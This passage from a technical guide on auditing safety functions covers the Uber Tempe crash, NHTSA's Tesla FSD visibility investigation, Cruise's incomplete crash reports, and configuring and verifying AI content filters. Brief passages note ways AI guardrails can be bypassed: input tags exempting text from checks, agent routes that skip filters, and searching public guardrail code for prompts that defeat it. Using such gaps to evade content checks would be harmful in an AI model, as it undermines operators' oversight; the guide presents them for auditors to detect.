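On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a modified Volvo XC90. Its factory-fitted automatic braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber disabled it during automated driving. Uber's own software detected the emergency but delayed its response. MCAS on the 737 MAX failed differently, by acting when it should have done nothing.

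### How the software lost track of a pedestrian

The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data. The car had eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h) when radar first detected the pedestrian, 5.6 seconds before impact and roughly 110 metres away. The software then kept changing its classification of her.

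| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object (from lidar) | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object by turns | Along the next lane or standing still |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
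| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Uber's software used each object's tracking history to predict its path, but it stopped using that history whenever the object's classification changed. The woman was walking across the road, but the software treated her as a series of new objects, most of which appeared to be stationary. When a classification lasted long enough to allow a prediction, the software predicted that she would follow the traffic lane, as a vehicle or bicycle usually does. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and it was not designed to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

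Nothing had broken, and the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, so an auditor who searched its fault records would have found no sign of a problem.

### Action suppression

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s² (0.71 g), or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s² per second. The software first held back the brakes for one second, or until the test driver took over, while it checked the hazard and calculated another path. It did not alert the driver to this step, which was called action suppression.

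According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber disabled automatic braking because it was concerned about nuisance alarms, in which its unfinished software would detect hazards that did not exist and make extreme manoeuvres to avoid them. It relied on the driver to deal with real emergencies.

After the second was up, the software checked whether braking within its limits could still prevent the collision. If so, it would brake up to those limits. If not, it would sound an alert and start slowing the car gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard when that would only make a collision less severe. In Tempe the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before impact, and the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h).

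The one-second wait was only part of the problem, because Uber also limited how quickly the car's braking could build up. When the wait began, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact. Tempe police determined that the car could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. If the brakes had taken 0.2 seconds to respond, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. Under Uber's limits, deceleration could increase by only 5 m/s² each second, so even without the wait the car would still have been travelling at about 56 km/h at impact. (These are rough figures based on the speeds in the NTSB timeline.) An auditor who found the wait, known as action suppression, and had it removed could therefore have believed the braking was fixed when it had barely improved.

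The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. She looked down towards her phone 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and the investigators concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe. They also blamed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers. The driver was the main protection in an emergency, and Uber had video evidence that this protection was not working. On the previous lap, a camera inside the car had recorded her looking down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same road.

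### Why Volvo's braking was off

Uber gave two reasons for disabling Volvo's system. Its own radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each could misread the other's signals. Volvo's brake controller also had no rule for which command to obey if both systems tried to brake at once. Ignoring these problems might have made the car brake unpredictably. But after the crash Uber made Volvo's collision warning and braking available during automated driving, which suggests that it could have solved the problems earlier. The NTSB criticised Uber for switching the systems off "without replacing their full capabilities".

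Volvo simulated what its system would have done, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's walking speed and angle. The collision warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on at 1.4 seconds. In 17 of the variations the car would have missed her, and in the other three it would have slowed to under 10 mph (16 km/h) before hitting her. This is good evidence, but it comes from the manufacturer, and Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that the pedestrian walked in a straight line at a constant speed. The car was also at the edge of the system's speed range, since Volvo had designed it to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph. The warning might have mattered as much as the brakes, because the driver looked up without an alarm about one second before impact, and an alarm could have made her look up a second and a half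 sooner.

The disabled automatic braking system left almost no trace. The module that records its activity held nothing about it from the trip because the system was off. A parts list would still have included automatic braking. The driver's inspection before each trip included the sensors, the cameras, the tablet and the button for taking back control, all of which belonged to Uber's system. To find the gap, an auditor had to ask which of the factory's safety functions still worked while Uber's software was driving.

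### Tesla's cameras and the function that checks them

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. It uses only cameras to detect the road ahead. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* reports that it also turned off the radar in older cars that had it. Some Teslas may therefore carry a radar that isn't used for driving, and a parts list would mislead an auditor, as it would have in Tempe.

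When it made this change, Tesla added a safety function called degradation detection, which is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust obscures the cameras' view and warn the driver early enough to take over. This is difficult because the evidence of poor visibility comes from the same cameras. Mud on one lens is fairly easy to recognise because the other cameras still have a clear view. Fog affects every camera at once (a common-cause failure), and an image in which haze hides a stopped car can look much like an image of an empty road.

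NHTSA began investigating in October 2024, after four crashes. In March 2026 it moved to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), lists the case as EA26002, covering an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. By then the agency had linked nine crashes to the problem. In those crashes, a pedestrian died in November 2023 and another person was injured.

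In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD did not detect that ordinary road conditions had impaired the cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes of the same kind, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA accepts that cameras will sometimes be impaired, so the suspected defect is the system's failure to detect the impairment and warn the driver in time.

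Tesla started work on an improved version on 28 June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. In its summary closing the first stage of the investigation, NHTSA wrote that it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

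NHTSA believes the true number of crashes among the 3.2 million cars could be higher than nine, because gaps in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from identifying every crash in which FSD was on. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents. Calculating a crash rate would require knowing how far these cars drove in fog, dust and glare.

Tesla says that the system cannot drive itself and that drivers must be ready to intervene at all times, Fortune (2024) reported when the investigation opened. Even when drivers can see fog, they cannot see how well the software is working in it. A driver wearing sunglasses may have a clear view of the road while the sun blinds the camera, and if the car keeps driving smoothly, the driver has little reason to suspect a problem.

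### What NHTSA asked Tesla

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July, contains 24 numbered requests. It is a useful model for auditing this kind of function because it divides the function into measurable intervals. For each kind of poor visibility, Tesla has to state how long the system takes to recognise the condition after it first comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it hands over control. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

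Other requests concern the threshold for a warning. NHTSA asks how often two versions of the detector were right, missed cases or raised false alarms, and whether Tesla changed the threshold between them. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes made the system miss more real dangers. A less sensitive detector would look like an improvement if Tesla reported only false alarms.

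In one of its requests, NHTSA asked why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether any studies had examined the effect on drivers. Tesla may have had a good reason, since people learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often. But without a chime, a driver who is looking away from the screen won't notice the alert. An auditor checking the new version against a list of functions would find the alert present and switched on, and would miss that it had become less noticeable.

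The press paid most attention to NHTSA's request about an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had handed over earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of cameras, and wants the related messages, test records and safety assessments. The title suggests that somebody at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it does not show what the document concluded or whether the tests behind it were sound.

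Tesla's answers were due by 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 answers, including the one on "Radar Saves Us". The answer about the yellow alert was still due in August. By early December no answers had become public, and NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation. Some answers may never become public. Tesla requested confidentiality for the whole of one earlier response, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that no public version exists.

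### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that extra sensors make a car less safe. If the radar and the cameras give conflicting readings, the software has to choose which to use, and Musk thinks this ambiguity adds more risk than the second sensor removes. A system with only cameras is also cheaper and simpler, and its engineers can focus on one kind of data.

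The argument has some force, because a second sensor helps only if the software combines the readings well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in fog a camera misses one stopped car in 10 and a radar independently misses one in 20. If either sensor can trigger the brakes, the automated car misses only one in 200, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either. If braking requires a detection from both, false alarms become very rare, but the automated car misses about one stopped car in seven, which is worse than the camera alone. Real systems use less crude rules, but someone still has to choose how much each sensor counts in different conditions.

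The Tempe crash offers evidence for both sides. It happened at night, and radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, while she becomes visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before. Uber's software failed to use the more than three extra seconds of warning, partly because the process that combined the sensor data kept reclassifying her. Musk's worry about conflicting data is therefore fair, but Uber addressed the problem after the crash by keeping the tracking history, whereas removing the radar would have left the car with less time to react.

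The usual complaint against radar is that it causes false braking, but there is little evidence on this. NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking by Teslas in 2022, the year after the company began to drop radar. It closed the case in July 2026 because the demonstrated hazard was low, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The decision doesn't establish whether cameras or radar cause more false braking, but it indicates that the agency is now more concerned about Teslas failing to notice poor visibility than about them braking unnecessarily.

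The case for a second kind of sensor looks stronger for detecting degradation in particular. Disagreement between sensors complicates steering, but it helps software detect that the cameras are failing. If radar detects a stopped object 80 metres ahead and the cameras show an empty road, the car can warn the driver and slow down without first determining which is right. Radio waves pass through fog and dust much better than light does, so radar would not fail along with the cameras. Lidar works well in the dark, but it helps less in fog because it uses light.

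Tesla may have a partial answer in what it calls direct photon counting, which uses the camera's raw signal. The company said in April 2025 that this eliminates the loss of vision from glare. It might well preserve detail in an image that would otherwise be overexposed, but it cannot recover light that dense fog scatters between a stopped car and the camera. NHTSA has asked for test results that would settle much of this, showing the distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and direct sunlight.

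### What crash rates reveal about one function

Companies often respond to doubts about a safety function by citing the crash record of the whole fleet. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis with cameras, radar and lidar, publishes analyses comparing its injury crashes per mile with estimates for human drivers. Such a comparison can show that the whole system injures fewer people than the drivers it replaces, which is probably what matters most to the public, but it provides much less evidence about any single part.

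Suppose a fleet has 100 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 500, an 80% reduction. One of the 100 happened in fog. If the fleet's fog detection then failed completely and crashes in fog doubled, it would have 101 crashes over the same distance, and the reduction would fall to 79.8%. No one would notice that change amid normal monthly variation. The loss of a function that acts every day, such as braking for slower traffic, would show up quickly.

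Tesla's crash figures for Europe, even if all correct, are almost no evidence about whether FSD detects poor visibility. Clubic's *Des vidéos de conducteurs de Tesla diffusées* reports on a public dashboard that Tesla launched in September 2026. It shows a crash rate 4.1 times lower with FSD than with manual driving, over 100 million kilometres in five countries. The FSD rate is based on only 12 collisions, so the true ratio could be anywhere from about two to eight. The data also cover only April to August, which leaves out the months when fog and low sun are most common in northern Europe.

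Tesla also chose the data and the method, and nobody has audited them independently. US Senator Markey's office (2026) cited a Reuters investigation in a complaint to NHTSA that the company appeared to have promoted FSD with misleading and incomplete statistics.

To learn about one function from fleet data, an auditor needs to count the times it was needed. For fog detection, the auditor needs the distance driven in fog with the system on, the number of warnings, and the number of times the cameras lost sight of something without a warning. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and model, which will not be enough to calculate a crash rate in fog. Total mileage can't replace these counts because cars can drive a long way without needing the function. Uber's test cars, for example, had driven the route in Tempe about 50,000 times before the crash.

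### Cruise: the manoeuvre after the crash

Any count of crashes also depends on companies describing them fully. On 2 October 2023, in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then started moving again with her underneath and dragged her about 6 metres. She survived with serious injuries.

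A safety function caused the second movement. A driverless car should normally not stay in a traffic lane after a minor collision, because other cars may run into it, so Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over. In its recall report to NHTSA that November, Cruise explained that the software had wrongly identified the collision as a side impact. Pulling over would have been reasonable after a minor side impact, but it was disastrous here. The autothrottle on the Turkish Airlines flight had likewise taken an action that suited only the situation it had inferred. Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a collision like this one.

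Cruise staff briefed NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day. The department wrote in its suspension order that Cruise had shown it video only up to the first stop, and that it had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had played the whole recording. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that staff had meant to rely on the video to show what happened, but that a poor internet connection had disrupted it in some meetings. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud, although staff in the meetings knew about it.

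Cruise's first crash reports to NHTSA, which federal rules required, left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over the incomplete reports. It also admitted to the US Department of Justice that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a $500,000 fine.

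A careful engineer working from that first report would have studied how the taxi braked and perhaps concluded that no driver could have stopped in time. The report would have given the engineer no reason to ask about the rule that made the car pull over.

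## Listing the safety functions and checking that each is switched on

An audit starts with a register, which is a list of every safety function in the system. For Cruise's taxis, the register would have included the pull-over rule. The auditor then checks whether each listed function is switched on.

### The register

Manuals, marketing, safety reports and code all describe safety functions, and the auditor needs all four because they often differ. A function that is in the code but not in the manual may be hidden control logic, as MCAS was for pilots. If a brochure lists a function that the code lacks, it may never have been built, or someone may have removed it later.

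The auditor also needs a rule for which functions to list. *Management of instrumented systems providing safety functions of low / undefined safety integrity*, guidance for inspectors at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives a broad one. When the risk assessment is unfinished, an automatic system counts as a safety function if the inspector can link its action to preventing an event likely to cause serious injury or environmental damage. The guidance also covers functions that reduce a risk by a factor of ten or less, which an operator might be tempted to leave out.

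The sample register below covers a car built to NHTSA's braking standard, a 737 MAX after its redesign, and a chatbot with Microsoft's default filter. The dates in the last column are invented.

| Function | Trigger | Inputs | Indicator | Default state | Who may disable it | Last acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: automatic emergency braking | Imminent collision with a vehicle (10–145 km/h) or pedestrian (10–73 km/h) | Cameras and radar | Sound and visual warning; telltale for a malfunction | On after each restart | Law enforcement; drivers only indirectly, for example through tow mode | 9 May 2026, on the road |
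| Aircraft: AOA Disagree alert | Readings more than 10 degrees apart for more than 10 seconds | Both angle-of-attack sensors | Message on the main flight display | On, with or without the optional dial | Nobody, since it is part of the approved design | Never in flight; 3 February 2026 in a ground test |
| Chatbot: content filter | Text rated medium or above for hate, sexual content, violence or self-harm | User's prompt and model's answer | Error code, or a note in the response | On, at medium | Customers with Microsoft's approval | 4 December 2026, 31 times |

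The last column means different things for different functions. An alert that has never appeared in flight may work perfectly, so the date of its last test matters more. If a busy chatbot's filter has blocked nothing for a month, something is probably wrong.

Deshpande's *Safety Instrumented Bypass Management* describes a similar database at Total's refinery in Port Arthur, Texas. For each safety function, the database also records what else protects against the same hazard, how to test the function, and what staff should do while the function is out of service. An entry like this for Uber's test cars would have listed the driver as another protection, which might have prompted someone to check the videos of drivers at work.

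A register can easily have gaps. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends obtaining a full inventory of a company's AI models and cross-checking it against training logs and deployment systems. A similar cross-check of safety functions also gives a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose an auditor finds 40 functions in the manuals and 50 in the code, with 32 in both. The manuals then cover 64% of the functions in the code. If they cover the same share of all functions, there are about 62 in total, and the auditor has found 58. The true total is probably higher, because a company that leaves a function out of one document may well leave it out of another.

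### Filters that start switched off

Like Google, Oracle leaves filters off by default. Its ready-to-use models have no guardrails by default apart from basic output filtering, according to *Guardrails for OCI Generative AI*. A developer can send text to a separate checking service, which returns a verdict but doesn't change what the model does, so the developer's own code presumably has to do the blocking.

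Mistral AI's *Moderation & Guardrailing* describes guardrails that the developer declares in each request or attaches to an agent, a model set up to carry out tasks with software tools. These guardrails check only the input, so they don't catch a harmful answer to an innocent-looking question. The developer can set a threshold between 0 and 1 for each category of harm. A threshold of 1 switches the category off, though someone unfamiliar with the scale might take it for the strictest setting. The "block_on_error" option makes the service reject a request when the moderation system fails. An auditor should record whether this option is on, because without it a failure may let everything through.

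Permission to disable a filter also varies within one service. Microsoft requires approval before a customer turns content filters partly or fully off, but any customer can switch off the prompt shields or change a filter's threshold. Without approval, a customer can raise the threshold from medium to high, so that the filter flags only the most severe content.

Google's documentation contradicts itself about default thresholds, as Microsoft's does about prompt shields. The Google Cloud page that lists "off" as the default also has instructions for sending web requests, which give the default as blocking at medium and above. Operators can avoid this ambiguity by setting every threshold explicitly, but if one is unset, an auditor has to check what the running system does.

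### What owners do with the switch

People change settings after delivery, and the best evidence of how often comes from cars. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) have checked vehicles that owners brought to dealerships for service. In an early study of 184 Hondas, reported by ITS International, forward collision warning was on in all but one car, while lane departure warning was on in only a third. Both functions kept their last setting between trips, so a driver who switched one off in annoyance could easily never use it again.

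IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) describes a later, larger survey in which lane systems were off in nearly half of the vehicles. IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024) reports the newest figures, from nearly 2,400 vehicles of various makes in the Washington, D.C., area. Lane systems were on in 87% of them, up from 51% in the earlier survey. Front crash prevention (collision warning or automatic braking) was on in 96%, up from 93%.

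The 87% combines two functions, warning a driver who drifts out of the lane and steering the car back. Most of these systems have both. Among vehicles with the steering function, 76% had it on, and another 11% had only the warning on. About a quarter of these vehicles therefore had steering switched off, and a register with a single row for the whole lane system would have missed nearly half of them. The 96% for front crash prevention includes many cars in which the driver can't turn it off, so the share must be lower among drivers who had a choice.

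IIHS credits much of the improvement to design. More carmakers now use vibrations in the seat or steering wheel instead of sounds, and more have moved the control from a button into a menu. Sound seems to matter a great deal, since visual speed warnings were on in 71% of vehicles and audible ones in 14%. Carmakers' systems differ in other ways too, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but it fits what drivers have told researchers about nuisance alarms.

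Surveys of cars at dealerships record the setting in the car instead of relying on the owner's memory. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* relied on owners' memory, and 87% of nearly 3,500 owners replied online that they usually kept driver monitoring on. But cars at dealerships are probably newer and better maintained than average, and a function that is on may still have a broken sensor.

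### Comparing the running system with its baseline

An operator can check settings across a whole fleet or service by comparing the running system with its baseline. The comparison should cover settings, software versions, user accounts, regions and feature flags. Feature flags let an operator turn part of the software on or off without installing a new version. Operators often use them to try a change on a few users first, so two people on the same version may have different safety functions.

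The baseline has to come from an approved document, because a copy of today's settings would make any existing fault look normal. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends an approved baseline for each type of model, with a way to detect unauthorised changes. On Microsoft's service, an operator can turn part of the baseline into a policy that sets minimum guardrail controls for every model deployed under a subscription.

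Two settings that look the same can have different effects. In Google Cloud's web console, filters assess text only by how likely it is to be harmful. For requests that software sends directly, the filters use both likelihood and severity by default, so "block only high" can block different text than it does in the console. Upgrading the model may also change Google's filters, which have no version numbers of their own.

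Microsoft's table of threshold settings calls "low" the least restrictive and "high" the most restrictive. This is backwards, because "low" flags content of low severity and above, while "high" flags only the most severe content. A baseline is safer if it describes the texts the filter must block rather than naming the setting.

The auditor also needs to know what happens when two guardrails apply to the same request. On Microsoft's service, an agent's guardrail replaces the guardrail of the model underneath. In Microsoft's example, the agent's guardrail has no violence check for calls to software tools, so the service doesn't scan those calls for violence, even if the model's guardrail includes that check. Some controls still in preview also have no effect on agents, even when the assigned guardrail includes them. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, instead combines the guardrails and applies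 the stricter control wherever they overlap.

AWS also lets operators use an access rule to reject requests without the required guardrail (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces policy based enforcement for responsible AI*, 2025). It later extended enforcement to all of an organisation's accounts, so that a central team can apply one guardrail to every request (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026).

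Exceptions remain even with central enforcement. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), an administrator who enforces a guardrail on one account must enforce it separately in every region. Administrators can also include or exclude particular models. In the preview version, developers could tag part of their input so that the guardrail checked only that part, unless the administrator set the service to ignore the tags. The instructions recommended "ignore", but the sample code beside them used "honor", so an administrator who copied the code would have left the bypass open.

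Sometimes the settings match the baseline and the function still doesn't run. *Azure AI Foundry (Classic) Content Filters not working* (Klymok, 2025) describes a developer's attempt to attach a filter to a model on Microsoft's service, set it to block at medium, and trigger every category through an agent that used the model. The filter never acted. A Microsoft support moderator replied that the setup was probably correct and that the agent route might not be enforcing the filter. A forum exchange can't establish the cause, but it shows why the auditor should check the route users take as well as the settings page.

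### Bypass registers

Some differences from the baseline are deliberate. Refineries and chemical plants need to bypass safety functions to test or repair them, and IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic protection in these plants, sets conditions for doing so. *A bypass by any name is risky. Time for a rethink?*, a white paper by Elliott from an equipment maker, reproduces the main clauses. The plant may keep running during a bypass only if a hazard analysis has found that substitute measures reduce the risk enough. Operators must know how long the bypass may last, and keys or passwords must prevent unauthorised use.

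A bypass register applies these conditions by recording an owner, a reason, the substitute protection and an expiry date for every bypass. In Deshpande's example, a petrol tank has a high-level alarm and a separate safety function that closes the filling valve automatically. If the automatic function develops a fault, the operator first confirms that the instrument is wrong and the tank isn't overfilling. The equipment's owner then signs the form, and staff put the substitute measures in place, such as checking that the right tank is connected and watching its level throughout filling. The bypass may last up to 60 hours, or five shifts. A supervisor can extend it, but when the extension runs out the refinery must have a long-term plan that provides equivalent protection.

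Expiry dates come from the plant's risk calculations. Ed Marszal, president of the safety consultancy Kenexis, explains in a company podcast that designers often assume a 72-hour limit so that a device that fails on Friday evening can wait for Monday's day shift. If a function may fail on at most one demand in 100, one 72-hour bypass a year uses up most of that allowance, because it makes the function unavailable for 0.8% of the time. If somebody forgets to remove the bypass for 30 days, that figure rises to 8.2%, about eight times the allowance. The substitute protection makes up for some of this, but it is often a person watching a gauge, and Marszal advises checking whether a person could react in time.

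A bypass register works only if people are willing to use it. *A safety device can't protect you if it is bypassed!* (2025), a safety bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), describes a refinery fire in the Netherlands in August 2017. A furnace had a safety function that shut off the burners when too little liquid was flowing through its tubes. The company had programmed the function's bypass to end after five minutes but had left older switches without timers beside the furnace. Operators thought five minutes was too short and used the old switches without following the bypass procedure. The function was in manual bypass when the flow stopped and a tube burst, and more than 100 tonnes of flammable liquid escaped and burned. Nobody was hurt, but the unit was out of service for about a year. The refinery's engineers later concluded that five minutes had been enough.

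An auditor who read only the official records would have missed that bypass, so someone also has to inspect the switches. Engineers can do the equivalent in software by forcing a value, which means fixing it in the control program regardless of what the sensor measures. If someone forces a tank's level to read 50%, the overfill protection stays on but can never act. Kenexis interprets the standard as allowing forcing only for maintenance, with a written procedure and controlled access. The auditor should ask for a list of forced values as well as a list of bypasses.

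The same register would work for AI models. If an operator turns off a chatbot's filter for a test, it might list the head of testing as the owner, access limited to testers' accounts as the substitute protection, and Friday at six as the expiry. The setting won't change back by itself, so the operator could schedule a program to restore the baseline then.

### Forty-eight configurations and twelve tests

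A service may be correctly configured in one place and not in another. Suppose a chatbot is available through three interfaces (a web app, a direct connection for other companies' software, and an agent) in four regions, to two types of account and in two model versions. That makes 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 48 configurations. With pairwise testing, the auditor chooses a smaller set in which every pair of settings appears together at least once. Twelve tests are enough here:

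| Region | Web app | Direct connection | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Free, old model | Business, new model | Free, new model |
| European Union | Business, new model | Free, old model | Business, old model |
| India | Free, new model | Business, old model | Free, old model |
| Japan | Business, old model | Free, new model | Business, new model |

The auditor needs at least 12 tests, because there are 12 pairs of interface and region and each test covers only one pair. In each configuration, the auditor checks which guardrail is in force. On AWS, for example, the response to a request includes information about the enforced guardrail.

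These tests find any fault that depends on one or two settings, as long as it appears every time. If an administrator forgot to enforce the guardrail in Japan, all three tests for Japan fail. If the guardrail is missing only for the agent in Japan, one test fails. But if it is missing only for business customers who use the agent in the United States, all 12 tests pass, because the only test of the agent in the United States uses a free account.

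Choosing values for any three of the four settings gives 76 possible combinations, and the 12 tests cover 48 of them, or 63%. A well-chosen set of 24 tests would cover them all. If a fault appears only under one exact combination of all four settings, there is a 25% chance that the 12 tests include that combination.

When a script can read the settings in a few seconds, the auditor may as well check all 48 configurations. Pairwise testing is more useful when each test takes a person's time or there are many more settings. Ten settings with four options each make more than a million configurations, but a few dozen tests can cover every pair of options. Either way, the auditor tests only the settings on the list, so if the list omits input tags, a bypass that depends on them can go undetected even when the auditor checks all 48 configurations.

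### Hashes, signed builds and attestation

Version numbers are weak evidence of which software is running, since someone can change a file without changing the number. A file hash is a short fingerprint that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one character almost certainly produces a different hash, so an auditor can check the installed file against the approved one by comparing their hashes. In a signed build, the maker also signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the file came from the maker and that nobody has altered it. The Cloud Security Alliance recommends signing AI model files, including the weights, and checking them before deployment.

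A correct file on the disk may not be the one that is running, and a tampered machine can report a false hash of itself. Attestation deals with this by having protected hardware measure the program as it loads and sign the result. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, used this method to let a developer prove that a guardrail ran while keeping the rest of an AI agent secret. It works as follows:

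1. The developer loads a public program, which contains the guardrail, into an isolated part of a computer.
2. The hardware records a hash of that program.
3. The developer loads the private agent, and the program passes the agent's inputs and outputs through the guardrail.
4. For each response, the hardware signs a document containing the program's hash and a second hash, calculated from the user's input and the response.
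5. The user checks the signature, compares the first hash with that of the published program, and recalculates the second from the conversation.

To test their system, Jin and colleagues changed the guardrail's code in ten trials, the signed document in 100 and the response in another 100. The checks detected every change. These trials show that the checks work against simple tampering, but a skilled attacker might target the hardware or look for a flaw in the program. The protected version took 25% to 38% longer to run the guardrail and generate responses, and signing added about a tenth of a second. The computer cost about 18 times as much to rent, but still only 19 cents an hour.

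The proof covers less than its name suggests. In the content-safety experiment, the attested program called a classifier, Llama Guard 3, on an outside company's server, and the hardware could not measure what was running there. Statistical tests can help establish which model a server is using. Users also have to trust AWS, which supplied the protected hardware, and a proof for one response gives no assurance about responses to other people.

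Attestation also can't show that a function works. Llama Guard 3 recognised only 54% of the unsafe texts in the experiment, and 41% of the texts it flagged were safe. A developer could therefore supply a valid proof with every response while nearly half of the unsafe material got through. A dishonest developer could get even more through by searching the guardrail's code, which has to be public, for prompts that defeat it. Jin and colleagues advise users to accept proofs only for guardrails that have done well in independent research and testing.

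## Tracing which inputs and hidden logic control the system

After confirming which software is running, an auditor still has to find out what can make it act. Auditors usually work backwards from each dangerous action to the sensor readings that can cause it. This requires internal access, and it can reveal hidden control logic and actions that depend on a single sensor.

### Working backwards from the action

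The auditor starts at the actuator and identifies which commands can move it, which parts of the software can issue those commands, and which readings each part uses. At every step the auditor notes whether one cause is enough or several must coincide, and records the results in a diagram called a fault tree. For each sensor at the bottom of the tree, the auditor asks what would happen if it were stuck, silent, late, or wrong but believable. Believable errors usually matter most, because software can easily reject an impossible reading. On Turkish Airlines 1951, the autothrottle acted on a false reading of −8 feet, which would have been normal for an aircraft on the runway.

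In 2010 NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronic throttle in Toyota cars could open without the driver's command, and NASA drew a fault tree for the 2005 Camry. When the driver's foot is off the pedal, the computer cuts the fuel above 2,500 rpm, so a wrongly opened throttle alone is not enough to race the engine. The fuel cut does not protect against a fault that looks like a pressed pedal, so the pedal has two sensors, and both must register a press before the throttle opens. Their voltages are offset from each other, which makes a fault that affects both less likely to produce a pair of voltages that the computer would accept as a real press.

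NASA found one real fault that got past some of these defences. A pedal from a car whose owner had complained contained a tin whisker, a hair-thin crystal that can grow on tin plating. The whisker had partly short-circuited the two signals. At first the computer responded correctly by storing a fault code, lighting a warning lamp and entering limp-home mode, which limits the throttle to about 15 degrees above idle. After the next restart, the protection depended on how the driver pressed the pedal. If the driver took more than half a second to press it the first half-inch, the throttle could jump, and it could open fully if the driver kept pressing. Braking no longer closed the throttle, but releasing the pedal did.

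If a mechanic cleared the fault code, the lamp stayed off and the driver had no warning that limp-home mode was unreliable. NASA saw no sign in warranty records that such faults were common.

### The authority table

The auditor can put the results in an authority table, which lists what each function can command, how far and how often it can do so, and who can override it. NASA drew a chart like this for the Camry's throttle, and the table below is based on NASA's findings.

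| Function | Readings it uses | What it can command | How often | Who or what can countermand it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Both pedal sensors | Throttle, up to fully open | Continuously while pressed | Driver, by releasing the pedal |
| Cruise control | Vehicle speed, switches on the steering column | Throttle, for acceleration of up to 0.06 g | Continuously until cancelled | Driver, by braking, cancelling or shifting to neutral; software, if speed drops by 9 mph |
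| Idle speed control | Temperatures, engine load | Throttle, up to 15 degrees | Continuously | Fuel cut; driver, by braking |
| Limp-home mode | The working pedal sensor | Throttle, up to about 15 degrees above idle | While the computer registers a pedal fault | Driver, by releasing the pedal or braking |
| Fuel cut | Both pedal sensors, engine speed | Fuel off above 2,500 rpm, on again at 1,100 | Whenever either sensor indicates a released pedal | Driver, by pressing the accelerator |

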